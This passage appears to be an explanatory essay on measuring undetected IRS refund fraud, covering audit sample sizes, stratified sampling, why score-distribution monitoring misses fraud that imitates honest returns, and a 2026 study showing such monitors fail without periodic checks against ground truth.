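The IRS receives around 100 million refund claims a year, so a rate of 0.1% could mean 100,000 stolen refunds, which is more than the 22,200 to 94,400 the IRS estimated for 2018. An audit of 3,000 returns that found no fraud would therefore not narrow the IRS's range, but it would test whether the range misses a large amount of well-disguised fraud. If 0.5% of accepted returns were fraudulent, the sample would contain about 15 of them.

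Tracking small changes takes many more audits. At a true rate of 0.05%, a sample of 30,000 would typically contain 15 frauds, and the 95% range would still run from about 0.03% to 0.08%. The IRS could use its staff more efficiently by sampling suspicious groups more heavily and adjusting the overall estimate to account for this. Suppose half of 50,000 missed frauds were among 1 million returns just below a threshold. A sample of 3,000 from that group would find about 75 frauds. The other 99 million returns would still need their own sample, and 3,000 of them would contain less than one fraud on average.

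Auditing 3,000 people is a small burden compared with holding 2.4 million honest returns, and the IRS could do it after paying their refunds. Establishing the truth in every case is harder. If 30 of the 3,000 never replied, up to 1% of the sample could be fraudulent, and the 0.1% limit would no longer hold. The auditors would also need a stronger identity check than the one thieves passed in 2015.

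### Why the scores can look normal

While they wait for labels, operators often watch for changes in the data they already have, such as the distribution of scores. This proxy monitoring can reveal new fraud that looks unusual, but not fraud that imitates honest cases.

Suppose thieves add 50,000 returns to 100 million honest ones and imitate the honest returns so well that both sets of scores have the same distribution. The number of returns at every score then rises by 0.05%, but each score's share of the total stays the same. The distribution of features, $P(X)$, doesn't change, while the chance of fraud for given features, $P(Y\mid X)$, rises. A monitor that uses only $X$ can't detect that rise.

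Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, demonstrated the problem using 590,540 online purchases, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then monitored its scores, its uncertainty and the purchases' features over five later periods. The monitors responded in all five periods when he added random noise to three features, but in none when he left the features alone and relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate.

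The second result was certain in advance because nothing the monitors measured had changed. Relabelling also removed frauds from the data instead of adding convincing new ones. The test therefore illustrates a logical limit and doesn't measure how often real thieves go undetected.

It also shows that a monitor can raise an alarm when little is wrong. In the first period, the monitors responded to noise that left the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, almost unchanged at 0.179 instead of 0.178. By the last period, relabelling had cut the F1 score from 0.142 to 0.008, but the monitors had not responded. Solozobov concludes that operators need periodic checks against the truth.

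Thieves rarely imitate every feature of a legitimate return. A 2019 law lets the IRS give its partners details of suspicious returns, such as the device that sent the return and how quickly someone completed it. Even a thief who copies a wage statement perfectly needs an account to receive the refund. The IRS could ask debit-card companies about a random sample of accepted refunds as well as the ones it suspects. This would be a cheap partial audit, but it would miss thieves whose accounts look normal.
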